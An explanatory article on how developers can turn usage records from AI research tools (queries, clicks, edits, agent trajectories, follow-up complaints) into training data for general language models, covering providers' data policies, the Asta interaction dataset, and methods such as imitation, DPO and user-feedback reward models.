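# Usage data from AI research tools as training signal for general models

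## Research tools, general models and the two routes between them

An AI research tool is a product that helps people search the literature, analyse data, write papers or write research code. Many such tools run on a general model, a language model that its developer built for many kinds of task and that also powers chatbots, coding assistants and other products. While people work, the tool records what they type, what it returns, what they click and what they change. These records are the tool's usage data, and a developer can turn them into training material for general models. Whether developers do this, how much it helps them and who can stop it vary by product.

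A biologist who works on antibiotic tolerance might ask a research tool to summarise the evidence on how dormant bacteria survive antibiotics. She gets back a report in several sections with citations, and opens two of the cited papers. One covers a single laboratory strain of *E. coli*, but the report presents its result as true of bacteria in general, so she tells the tool that the claim is wrong and explains why. Then she pastes in a paragraph from her unpublished draft and asks for a revision. She keeps the first half of the new version and rewrites the second half herself.

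Nearly all of this can leave a record that a model could later learn from. Her question is an example of what working scientists ask. Her two clicks show which sources caught her attention, though a person can click on a citation out of suspicion as easily as out of trust. Her objection is an expert's judgement of a particular sentence, with a reason. Her rewritten half-paragraph can be paired with the tool's version to compare what the model wrote with what a specialist was willing to put her name to. Her thoughts while she read the two papers aren't recorded, and neither is the chat with a colleague that settled the matter.

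How much of a session a tool stores depends on the company that runs it. The research institute Ai2 keeps records of how scientists use its assistant, Asta. These include the sections users expand, the citations they click and the reports they return to days later, according to Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026). In Prism, OpenAI's workspace for writing papers, the assistant's snippets come with Keep and Undo options, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism*. A developer could infer from either choice whether the suggestion was good enough to keep.

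### How a model learns from such records

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Training adjusts these weights, starting with pretraining, a long first pass over an enormous body of text. The model predicts how an unfinished sentence continues, and the training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes this process as running across millions of sentences. According to OpenAI, the finished model keeps no copies of them, only weights that reflect their patterns.

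Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers and acts. In the simplest form of post-training, developers train the model to imitate good answers. The biologist's corrected paragraph could serve as one such answer, with her original draft and her request as the prompt.

Reinforcement learning, the other main method of post-training, doesn't require example answers. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This happens even when the reward doesn't measure what the developer intended. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, from a human judge, from a second model that predicts what human judges would prefer, or from users' reactions.

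When a model works as an agent, taking many steps and calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, the unit of training is usually the trajectory. This is the ordered record of one task, from the request through every step and tool result to the outcome. The biologist's trajectory would hold her question, the tool's searches, the passages it retrieved, the report, her objection and the corrected text. Trajectories can be much longer than hers. A speaker at AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, described a coding agent whose attempts during training run to hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and include hundreds of tool calls.

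Users' reactions provide explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a rating or verdict that the user gives on purpose, like a thumbs-down or the biologist's message that a claim is wrong. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from what the user does or says next. The biologist kept half of a paragraph, for example, so that half was presumably acceptable. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a person who has opted out of training can still rate a response, and the company may train on the entire conversation around that rating. If the biologist had been working in ChatGPT and had opted out, a thumbs-down on the faulty claim could still make her unpublished paragraph available for training.

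Logs also become less useful as models change. On-policy data comes from the same version of the model that is now being trained. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they update their coding model quickly partly to keep their data on-policy, because training on data from an older version is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The biologist's objection was to a sentence one model wrote, and a model released six months later may never make that mistake or may make a different one. Her question stays useful for longer, because a developer can put it to the new model and score the answers.

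### Data and money

A narrow research tool can feed a general model through its data. The tool's records become examples, rewards or new tasks for training a model that serves everybody. OpenAI counts information from its users, human trainers and researchers as one of three primary sources for its foundation models, alongside the public internet and material from partner organisations. On a help page about whether to share data, it also says that training on users' content helps improve the models' "general capabilities and safety". OpenAI gives no figures for this claim, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

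The tool can also contribute to a general model through revenue. A laboratory pays for subscriptions, or the company behind the tool pays a model developer for each call to its model, and the developer can spend the income on computing power, staff and paid annotation for the next model. This works even when no usage is logged, as with a hospital that pays for the tool but forbids any storage of its prompts.

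A research tool can also produce usage records from people who pay nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026) described the workspace as free, with no subscriptions or seat limits, and announced that more powerful features would come through paid ChatGPT plans over time. Free and subsidised access has since become common in this market. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all sell product lines under a scientific label, and lists an Anthropic plan for up to 10,000 heads of research groups at non-profit institutions, with free standard seats and premium seats at $15 a month. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Science* news page advertised free access to its frontier models for 200,000 researchers. These offers do not prove that the companies want the data, as they may want future customers or scientific results to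 show. Whether a free seat yields any training material depends on the terms of the account.

A research tool's records may be used to train a general model, and its revenue may help pay for that training. Much depends on the relationship between the operator (the company or institution that runs the tool) and the model provider (the company that trains the model behind it).

### Who holds the records

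**The provider runs the tool itself.** Prism is the clearest example. OpenAI launched it in January 2026, with its model GPT‑5.2 built into the editor. It based Prism on Crixet, a platform it had bought for writing in LaTeX (the typesetting system common in mathematics and physics). OpenAI therefore held the manuscripts, the requests and the accepted or rejected suggestions, and it also trained the model. In its help pages, OpenAI promises Prism users full control over whether their data helps improve its models. It also says that Prism does not use zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, and that it keeps logs for a period to improve the product.

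The default setting matters because many people never change it. OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it does not train on content from business accounts unless the organisation opts in. Prism opened to personal accounts, with access for organisations to follow. A biologist doing the same work on the same paper could therefore fall under either default, depending on who set up her account.

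Prism will close on 1 January 2027, according to *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026), a report on the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. OpenAI will delete the stored data and has published a guide for moving projects to Codex, its coding agent. Deleting the manuscripts does not by itself reverse any changes that earlier training on them made to a model's weights. Codex has a separate setting for training on full working environments, and a user's ChatGPT privacy choices do not affect that setting.

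A provider can also run a research tool while holding less of its users' data. In June 2026 Anthropic released a workbench for analysing data, searching literature and drafting manuscripts. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) describes it as running on the researcher's own computer or on a remote machine such as a laboratory's cluster. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workspace built specifically for researchers* reports that only the context the model needs goes to Anthropic, so a large dataset can stay in the laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, the company may still train on inputs and outputs that users submit as feedback, that it has flagged for breaking its usage policy, or that users have opted to share.

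**A separate company runs the tool and calls a provider's model.** The scientific publisher Elsevier does this. According to its *AI use FAQ*, it picks a model for each task from several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and runs the models on cloud services from Microsoft or Amazon. The user deals with Elsevier, but her question also passes through at least one other company's systems.

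Elicit, an assistant for literature reviews, is an example of an operator that restricts its own use of customer data. Under its *Terms of Service for Authorized Users* (2025), which cover people who work under a team or enterprise account, content remains the user's property as between the user and Elicit, and Elicit may use what the user supplies only to provide its service. In a customer FAQ, Elicit also promises enterprise customers that their papers, prompts and outputs will never be used to train models. In the *Data Processing Addendum*, customers authorise Elicit to pass personal data to listed subprocessors, which are outside firms that handle data on its behalf.

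The operator of such a tool could train on the records it keeps, as far as its terms allow, and the provider could train on the traffic it receives, as far as its contract with the operator allows. OpenAI does not train on traffic through its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) unless the customer, in this case the operator, opts in. The biologist has no account with the provider and no setting to change there, so she has to rely on a contract between two companies to know what happens to her objection about *E. coli*. The operator pays the provider for use of the model whether or not the contract permits training.

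**A company trains its own model on its users' activity.** Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Programmers of every kind use the editor, so it is a research tool only when the code is research code, but Cursor has described its training on live users in unusual detail. Cursor holds prompts, code and editor actions, and may train on them when a user has switched off Privacy Mode, according to a copy of its terms from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* traces the resulting specialist model, Composer, to Kimi, another company's general model, whose weights are publicly available.

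At first this was arguably a closed loop, with coding data going into a coding model. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that it now belonged to SpaceX, which also develops the general model Grok, and pointed to Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two could build together. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, gives the price as $60 billion. Joint development does not prove that users' logs went into Grok 4.6, but the same company now holds those logs and trains a general model, and this change required no action from the editor's users.

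Like Elicit and Elsevier, Cursor has relied on other companies' models, which it offers alongside its own, so who holds the usage records can depend on which model the user picks. Two weeks after SpaceX took over Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its supply of models, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November 2026, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service.

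Ai2, a non-profit, has released queries and clicks from Asta as an open dataset. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) analyses the data. The dataset includes only users who agreed to share their interactions. Ai2 left out user identities and removed queries that a language model had flagged as containing personal information. Ai2 says it released the data so that the whole field can study how scientists use such tools. Outsiders can also check Ai2's findings against the data, which they cannot do with the summary statistics that commercial providers publish. But any developer can download the records, including one that trains general models and has never had a scientist as a customer. Ai2 receives no usage fee from that developer and has no practical way to recall the copies.

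## What a research tool records about its users' work

A trainer can learn from a query what the user wanted, but not whether they got it. The result of an experiment the user ran afterwards could show whether the tool's advice was good, but it rarely reaches the tool's logs. Clicks, ratings, follow-up messages, edits and agent trajectories fall between these two, listed roughly from least to most informative about whether the tool helped.

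The best public evidence on the simpler records of scientists' work is the Asta Interaction Dataset, which Ai2 released in February 2026. It contains 258,935 queries and 432,059 clickstream events (clicks and similar actions in the interface) from two tools, recorded from February to August 2025. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers with a little generated commentary. ScholarQA writes a report in several sections with in-text citations, and each section stays folded under a short summary until the user opens it.

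Ai2's language-model filter for personal information removed fewer than 1% of the queries that users had agreed to share. A filter like this could still let through confidential research, such as an unpublished hypothesis with no name attached, and some users pasted unfinished manuscripts into the query box.

### Queries

Scientists write much more to these tools than they type into ordinary academic search. Ai2 compared the two tools with keyword search on Semantic Scholar, the academic search engine that Asta connects to.

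| Average per query | PaperFinder | ScholarQA | Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 17.04 | 36.96 | 5.35 |
| Constraints, such as a date range or a required method | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Named things and concepts | 4.00 | 5.14 | 2.25 |
| Relations, such as "X influences Y" | 2.17 | 2.68 | 1.20 |

A ScholarQA query is about seven times as long as a keyword search, and the extra words can make it a better training task. One user pasted in a template with more than 15 blanks for the drug sacubitril, beginning with its chemical name, registry number and molecular formula. A developer could look up those answers and score a new model's attempt automatically. Another user's query was only "E-commerce", which is too vague to have a clear correct answer. A third user wanted a PhD proposal that would get past plagiarism detection, so a developer would first have to decide whether a model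 should learn to satisfy that request.

Ai2 also built a taxonomy of the queries, covering what users want, how they phrase it and what conditions they set. Its researchers developed the categories with a language model from samples of 1,000 queries, then used another model to label 30,000 random queries. A query can have several labels. Of the 17 intents in ScholarQA, broad exploration of a topic was the most common, at 51.6% of queries, followed by requests to explain a concept (28.2%) and questions about causes and relationships (19.1%). Requests to draft an academic document appeared in 6.2% of queries, and requests for help interpreting data in 1.1%. In PaperFinder, 65% of queries involved broad exploration.

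These shares partly reflect the two tools' purposes, since people bring literature questions to a literature tool. They also limit what a general model could learn from the records, which contain few examples of scientists working through their own measurements.

Queries become more specific as people gain experience with Asta. Ai2's researchers followed the same users over time and found that broad exploration fell from 61.2% of queries at the earliest stage to 53.5% at the most experienced. Requests for evidence to support a particular claim rose from about 6% to nearly 10%, and queries that specified a method rose from 42% to 47%. The later queries are probably more valuable for training, because they are harder to answer and the answers are easier to check. But outsiders can't tell which queries came later in a person's use of the tool, because the released data has no user IDs.

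### Clicks and ratings

Counting clicks on citations as approval can be misleading, as in the Asta data. Between a user's first and fourth query, the rate of clicking on the evidence inside ScholarQA reports rose by 27%, while clicks on paper links in PaperFinder fell by 24%. Ai2's researchers suggest that experienced users could get what they needed from PaperFinder's list itself, and don't think the tool was getting worse. If they are right, users sometimes don't click because the tool has worked.

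Clicks also depend on what the person asked for. When users asked PaperFinder to generate or expand text, which Ai2 had not designed it to do, the odds of a click on a paper were about half those for other queries. A trainer who rewarded clicks without adjusting for this would partly reward the model for the kind of query it received.

The log also records how people read reports. ScholarQA users skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in just over half of reports. About half of ScholarQA users and 42% of PaperFinder users returned to an earlier report, typically some hours later. People who return to a report presumably get some use from it, but the log can't show whether they are citing it or trying to work out what is wrong with it.

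A thumbs rating is an explicit judgement, so it ought to be more informative than any of this, but users rated fewer than 2% of Asta's reports. If each of the 258,935 queries produced one report, that leaves at most about 5,200 rated reports, or fewer than 190 for each of the 28 fields of study that Ai2 distinguishes, if spread evenly. The rating also applies to the whole report, so a thumbs-down from the biologist would not show that she objected to one sentence about *E. coli*.

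Ai2's researchers chose link clicks over ratings as their measure of success. At least 15% of PaperFinder reports received a link click, and people who clicked a link were more likely to come back to Asta than people who gave a thumbs-up. Their more detailed breakdown supports the slightly weaker claim that link clicks predicted return at least as well as a thumbs-up among people who had already made at least one query.

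Whether users return is a weak measure of quality. Only 10% of first-time users who ran into a serious error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked, so return depends in large part on whether the software ran. The researchers also had a language model judge the reports, and users came back after 62.3% of those it judged good and 54.7% of those it judged poor. That difference is statistically significant, but far too small for a trainer to infer from one user's return that a particular report was good.

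### What the public files leave out

The dataset's six files contain the queries, the sections users opened, their clicks on paper links, the reports' section titles, the papers the reports cited, and the papers PaperFinder listed, with their positions. A hashed identifier (a code that hides the original one) connects records from the same report. Ai2 also mentions clicks on evidence in its announcement, but none of the six file descriptions covers them.

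The files do not include the ratings, the written comments or the text of the reports. An outside developer therefore gets the question and some weak signs of interest, but not the answer that the user was reacting to. Ai2 names no licence for the dataset in its announcement. It released a separate Asta dataset, which counts how often reports cite each paper, under ODC-BY, a licence that permits reuse with attribution, but that licence does not cover the queries and clicks.

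The tool's records also lack edits and later outcomes, which matter most for training and which no amount of click data can replace. An edit can show that the user was dissatisfied with an answer and also supply a better one. An outcome can show that an answer was wrong even when the user was happy with it.

### Follow-up messages and edits

The biologist raised the objection about the single strain in a follow-up message, and the public Asta data contains few such messages. ScholarQA did not accept follow-up questions during the collection period, and Ai2's researchers analysed only the first query of each PaperFinder conversation. Some users wanted a conversation anyway and typed their requests into the feedback form. One liked the report but needed a historical component, and another complained that the report left out key details from a 2013 paper.

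Coding assistants give a better idea of how often people object when a tool lets them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, from open-source programmers who had installed a logging tool called Entire. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users responded to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Including interruptions, the figure was about 50%.

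The gap between half of all turns and fewer than 2% of reports is so large that a developer looking for judgements should probably read the conversation before the ratings, even though programmers and biologists may well complain at different rates and a language model sorted the messages. Follow-ups are also ambiguous, because some users change their minds halfway through and may ask for something different even when the first answer was exactly what they had asked for.

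An edit is more useful for training when it replaces the tool's words with better ones. Entire links each coding session to the commit (a saved set of changes to a program) that follows it, and records which lines the person wrote and which the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues used these records to find that about 59% of the agents' code survived into commits. Programmers left out most of the rest without rewriting it, so a model has no better version to learn from.

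Survival is also a poor guide to quality. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% where people and agents shared the writing. The researchers say this could mean that the agent's output was closer to what people wanted, or that people were checking less. Their security scan gives some support to the second explanation. It found 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code that agents wrote almost alone, compared with 0.15 in the shared code.

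Commercial coding tools collect edits too. GitHub says it may train the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant, on data from individual subscribers who have not opted out. This data includes output that the user accepted or modified, prompts, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names and navigation patterns, use of Copilot's features, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

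A tool for scientific writing can collect the same sort of record if the writing happens inside it, as it does in Prism. If the biologist copies her paragraph into a word processor and fixes it there, the tool has no record of the correction. Even when the tool logs an edit, it doesn't record the reason. She may have cut a sentence because it was false, because the journal has a word limit, or because her co-author disliked it.

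### Agent trajectories

A trajectory can show where a piece of work went wrong. If an agent searched well but misread the third paper, the log contains the search, the passage and the sentence that misreported it. Such logs contain far more actions than explanations. In an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, which had 5,851 sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted 41,622 written replies, 11,954 passages of the model's thinking and 355,942 tool uses, or more than eight tool uses per reply.

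Public collections of such logs have grown very large, at least for programming. According to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), most coding agents leave no public logs, but Copilot's cloud agent does. The study links each trajectory to human reviewers' comments and to what the agent did in response, so a reader can trace an objection to the repair.

*AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions in 40,565 popular public repositories, including sessions that failed, and collecting them did not require developers to opt in. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 more that programmers exported with the tool SpecStory and left in public repositories.

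Logs from scientific work are scarcer. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) released trajectories from two coding agents, CodeScribe and Claude Code, that had worked on the scientific program MCFM. The files show tool calls and token counts, but the reasoning summaries returned by Anthropic's interface were removed, so a trainer could learn what the agents did but much less about why. The data is under the permissive MIT licence and comes with advice to follow the model providers' policies.

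A tool's records can also lack the scientist's own reasoning. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) draws on data from 2025, when most of the researchers it surveyed were not yet using agents that run and repair their own code. It concludes that future studies will probably have to watch scientists at work, because their checks "may not be legible in code or chat logs". A biologist might reject a growth curve at a glance because she has grown the bacteria herself and knows they don't grow that fast. The log would contain only a request to run the analysis again.

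Because of storage rules, an older log may also contain an analysis without the data needed to check it. According to Ai2's *Frequently asked questions*, Asta's data analysis tool deletes uploaded datasets after seven days, while the summaries and results stay available to the user. Deleting the data protects the user, and Ai2 says it never trains on the uploaded files.

A complete trajectory can end in a wrong answer even if every step succeeded. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tested coding agents on laboratory tasks. The agents typically found the instruments and ran the measurements, but they often failed to extract the correct physical quantity from the results. When given the complete reference data instead of a measurement session, they did much better but still made errors. A trainer who treated every finished measurement as a success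 would have rewarded many of the failures.

### Later outcomes

In programming, an automatic test can often determine the outcome of a task within minutes. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses an open collection of 258,000 coding trajectories, of which about 155,000 passed their tests and 103,000 failed. A model generated all of them, with no customer involved, by working on tasks that came with a way to run the code.

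The biologist finds out whether her work succeeded months later, outside the tool. A journal may accept her paper, or an experiment that the tool suggested may work, but the log won't include either result unless she reports it or the operator looks for it. Even if the log did include the result, it would be hard to interpret as a label for the tool's report. Reviewers can accept a paper that contains a false sentence from the tool, and an experiment can fail because somebody contaminated the sample. The report was also only a small part of the work that led to the result, so it's unclear how much it helped or hurt.

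Another Asta feature gives some idea of how patchy such labels are. It reads up to 100 papers and proposes theories with testable predictions, and researchers compared some of these predictions with papers that came out later. Ai2 reports that only about half had a later paper to check against and that most of those held up, though the riskier predictions did so far less often. Training only on the checkable half would favour questions that other scientists had chosen to study.

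Outcomes are much easier to record when the whole experiment runs on a computer. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a collection of research attempts by AI agents, covering roughly 6,400 hours of work. An average attempt took 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments and nearly four revisions of the research idea. The collection keeps the full trajectory and development history, and labels each solution with its measured improvement over an earlier result that the system had reproduced. The Asta logs lack this kind of outcome data, and a developer can produce more of it without recruiting scientists as users. But the labels only measure improvement on a fixed problem, so they don't show whether a scientist would have thought the problem worth working on.

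## How logged interactions become model updates

Suppose the biologist's report contains the sentence "One study shows that bacteria survive ampicillin by going dormant" and cites the paper on a single laboratory strain of *E. coli*. She replies that the paper tested only that strain. The tool changes the sentence to "One study shows that a laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives ampicillin by going dormant", which the citation supports. The log now contains a faulty answer, an objection and a corrected answer.

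A developer can use a record of a faulty answer, the user's objection and the repaired answer to update a model's weights in at least four ways. The developer can train the model to imitate the repaired answer, or to prefer it to the faulty one. The developer can also train a second model to predict user satisfaction and use its scores as a reward. A fourth method measures how the objection changes the probability that the model gives to each word of its own answer.

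Few companies release their users' conversations with research tools, so the public experiments mostly use WildChat, a dataset of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Most of the models in these experiments have 4 to 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The results show that the methods can work, but they don't show how much a large developer would gain from scientists' logs.

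### Finding the feedback

Few users rate an answer, so a developer usually has a language model read the follow-up messages and judge whether the user was satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% started a conversation and 40% moved on to a new request. Another 27% returned to the earlier request with some feedback, nearly 5% repeated it without adding anything, and just over 1% expressed satisfaction.

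*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found less feedback in the same dataset. Of the 10,000 follow-up messages sampled, 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral, while the counts by Jin and colleagues imply that about 38% of follow-ups carried feedback. Jin and colleagues probably found more because they also counted messages in which users refined or clarified their request. Under their definition, the biologist gives feedback when she adds "only papers since 2020", even if the first answer was exactly what she had asked for.

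Ratings can still help to build the labeller. *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* describes SPUR, a procedure that starts from conversations in which users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model extracts the reasons for satisfaction or dissatisfaction from the users' messages, condenses them into a checklist, and applies it to new conversations. Microsoft compared SPUR's verdicts with real ratings using the F1 score, which combines how many of a labeller's verdicts are right with how many of the true cases it finds. SPUR scored 77.4, and GPT-4 without the checklist scored 74.1. An ordinary reward model, trained on the preferences of people outside the conversation, scored only 17.8, so a developer who used a ready-made reward model to label old logs could badly misjudge what the users thought.

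*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted SPUR's checklist to WildChat and found feedback in about 13% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. Agreement between GPT-4's labels and those of human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between the humans themselves. The biologist's objection would be easy for such a labeller to detect, but if she had silently opened another paper instead, there would have been no message to label.

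### Imitating the good sessions

Imitation starts from sessions that seem to have gone well. Each training example consists of a context *x*, such as the biologist's question and the passages that the tool retrieved, and a target answer *y*. The training program splits the answer into tokens and computes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability it assigns to the target token $y_i$, given the context $x$ and the earlier target tokens $y_{<i}$. A token with probability 0.10 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with probability 0.50 adds 0.69. Reducing the total loss makes the model more likely to write that answer in that context.

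The developer has to decide which part of the session the model should imitate. If the filter keeps the biologist's whole session because it ended well, the model also learns to write the faulty sentence, since the loss treats every target token alike and nothing marks "bacteria" as the mistake. It is safer to use only the repaired sentence as the target. If the context still includes her objection, though, the model learns to accept a correction. To teach it to get the claim right the first time, the developer has to leave only her question and the sources in the context.

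*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation without selecting the good sessions. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was trained on the assistant's replies in the WildFeedback conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 37.9 to 18.9. That score is the percentage of 805 open-ended requests on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.1 to 51.2.

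The experiment shows how much imitating the wrong sessions can harm a model, but it was a side check on a different method and not a fair test of imitation. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations, and some of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of the tests.

Imitating better answers also worked less well than other methods. When Jin and colleagues trained a model to imitate only the preferred answers in their data, it improved less than when they trained it on preferred and rejected answers together. They attribute this to the lack of bad examples to learn from. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) similarly reports that, for an agent that recommends products, imitation did substantially worse than every variant trained on users' reactions.

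### Training on rejected and corrected answers

A correction gives the developer two answers to the same request, one better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a way to train on such pairs, usually shortened to DPO. They began with the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human preferences:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

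Training favors answers with a high reward *r* but penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of itself from before this training. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift into answers that are unlike the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores inaccurately.

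Optimising this directly requires a reward model and repeated sampling of new answers. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the model that best meets the objective already implies the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the request, so it cancels when the two answers respond to the same request. They then assumed that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ and the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. Training the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible then gives the DPO loss:

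$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\big]$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the biologist's case, $y_w$ is the repaired sentence, about the laboratory strain, and $y_l$ is the faulty one, about bacteria. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If training makes $y_w$ ten times as probable as it was under the frozen copy, and $y_l$ a tenth as probable, then with $\beta$ = 0.1 the number inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. The weight of this pair in the update also falls, from 0.50 to 0.39, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

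DPO uses her correction more precisely than imitation does. Both sentences begin "One study shows that", and the probabilities of these shared words cancel, so the loss depends only on the words that follow.

#### WildFeedback

Most users who complain don't write a better answer themselves, so $y_w$ has to come from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply it when they built WildFeedback. For each reply that provoked a complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted. The conversation up to that point became the prompt, and the original reply became the rejected answer. GPT-4 then wrote the preferred answer, with instructions to follow the summary and keep the answer safe. This produced 20,281 pairs. The users never saw the preferred answers, so each pair combines a real complaint with a guess about what would have satisfied the user.

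Shi and colleagues trained each model for one pass on the preferred answers by imitation, then for one pass on the pairs by DPO. Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3 to 34.9 on AlpacaEval. The same model reached 32.5 when trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 chooses the better of two answers without user feedback, so most of the gain did not require users' complaints. The researchers describe the advantage of their data as consistent, but Qwen 2 scored slightly higher with UltraFeedback when GPT-4 wrote the answers in both datasets (40.6 against 39.4).

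#### Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built preference pairs using the model they were training. They call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, although the updates use DPO. They kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's small open model, write new replies. When a user had followed up with feedback, the same model revised its reply to address it. The revision became the preferred answer, and the earlier reply became the rejected one.

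They also summarised each user's past conversations into a short "persona", such as a preference for expert-level answers with statistics, and added it to the context during training. If the biologist's persona recorded that she wants claims limited to the organisms tested, the model could learn to limit its claims this way for her without doing so as much for everyone else.

The personalisation test used the last five conversations of 100 users, which were held out from training. OpenAI's o3 judged each model's replies against ChatGPT's original ones, given the user's history. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons and the trained model won 52.0%, or 54.9% when it could also write and use a persona during the test. A control model trained on replies regenerated without the user's feedback won 46.3%. On AlpacaEval, where the judge has no information about the user, training raised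 the score from 20.9 to 35.2, but the control reached 34.7. Users' feedback therefore helped mainly with satisfying users like those in the data.

Filtering improved the model far more than the volume of conversations did. The researchers discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original reply, and also filtered out low-quality prompts. The model improved by 23.4 points on the personalised test with the filters, but by only 2.5 without them. Variety among users also helped. A dataset from 1,268 users worked better than one of similar size from 10 users, which matters for a narrow research tool with few, similar customers.

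They also ran a reasoning experiment that comes closer to the biologist's objection, but they simulated the users because no public dataset contained real conversations of this kind. They started with 10,000 incorrect math solutions in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps. The simulated user said only that a marked step seemed wrong, and the model revised its solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The method can therefore use an objection that points to an error without supplying the right answer. However, the simulated objections were accurate because they came from the annotators' marks.

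### Training a reward model

DPO on logged pairs can use the biologist's objection only for the question she asked, while a reward model trained on her feedback and other users' can score answers that no user has read. Peng and colleagues trained such a model on WildChat.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b first sorted users' follow-ups into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It chose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level. Because praise is rare, the researchers then relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive when the user had praised a reply on the same topic within two turns. They dropped the remaining neutral cases and numbered the other four levels from 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 labelled answers.

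Her objection would become a 2, for error correction. The reward model learns to predict that number from her question and the faulty report. Its input doesn't include her explanation that the paper tested a single strain, and it can't open the cited paper to check. It would have to learn from many similar cases that users object to claims broader than their sources.

The four levels have an order, but the distance between them is unknown. The reward model therefore estimates three separate probabilities, that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and minimises

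$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big[\mathbb{I}(y>k)\log P(y>k \mid x) + (1-\mathbb{I}(y>k))\log(1-P(y>k \mid x))\big]$$

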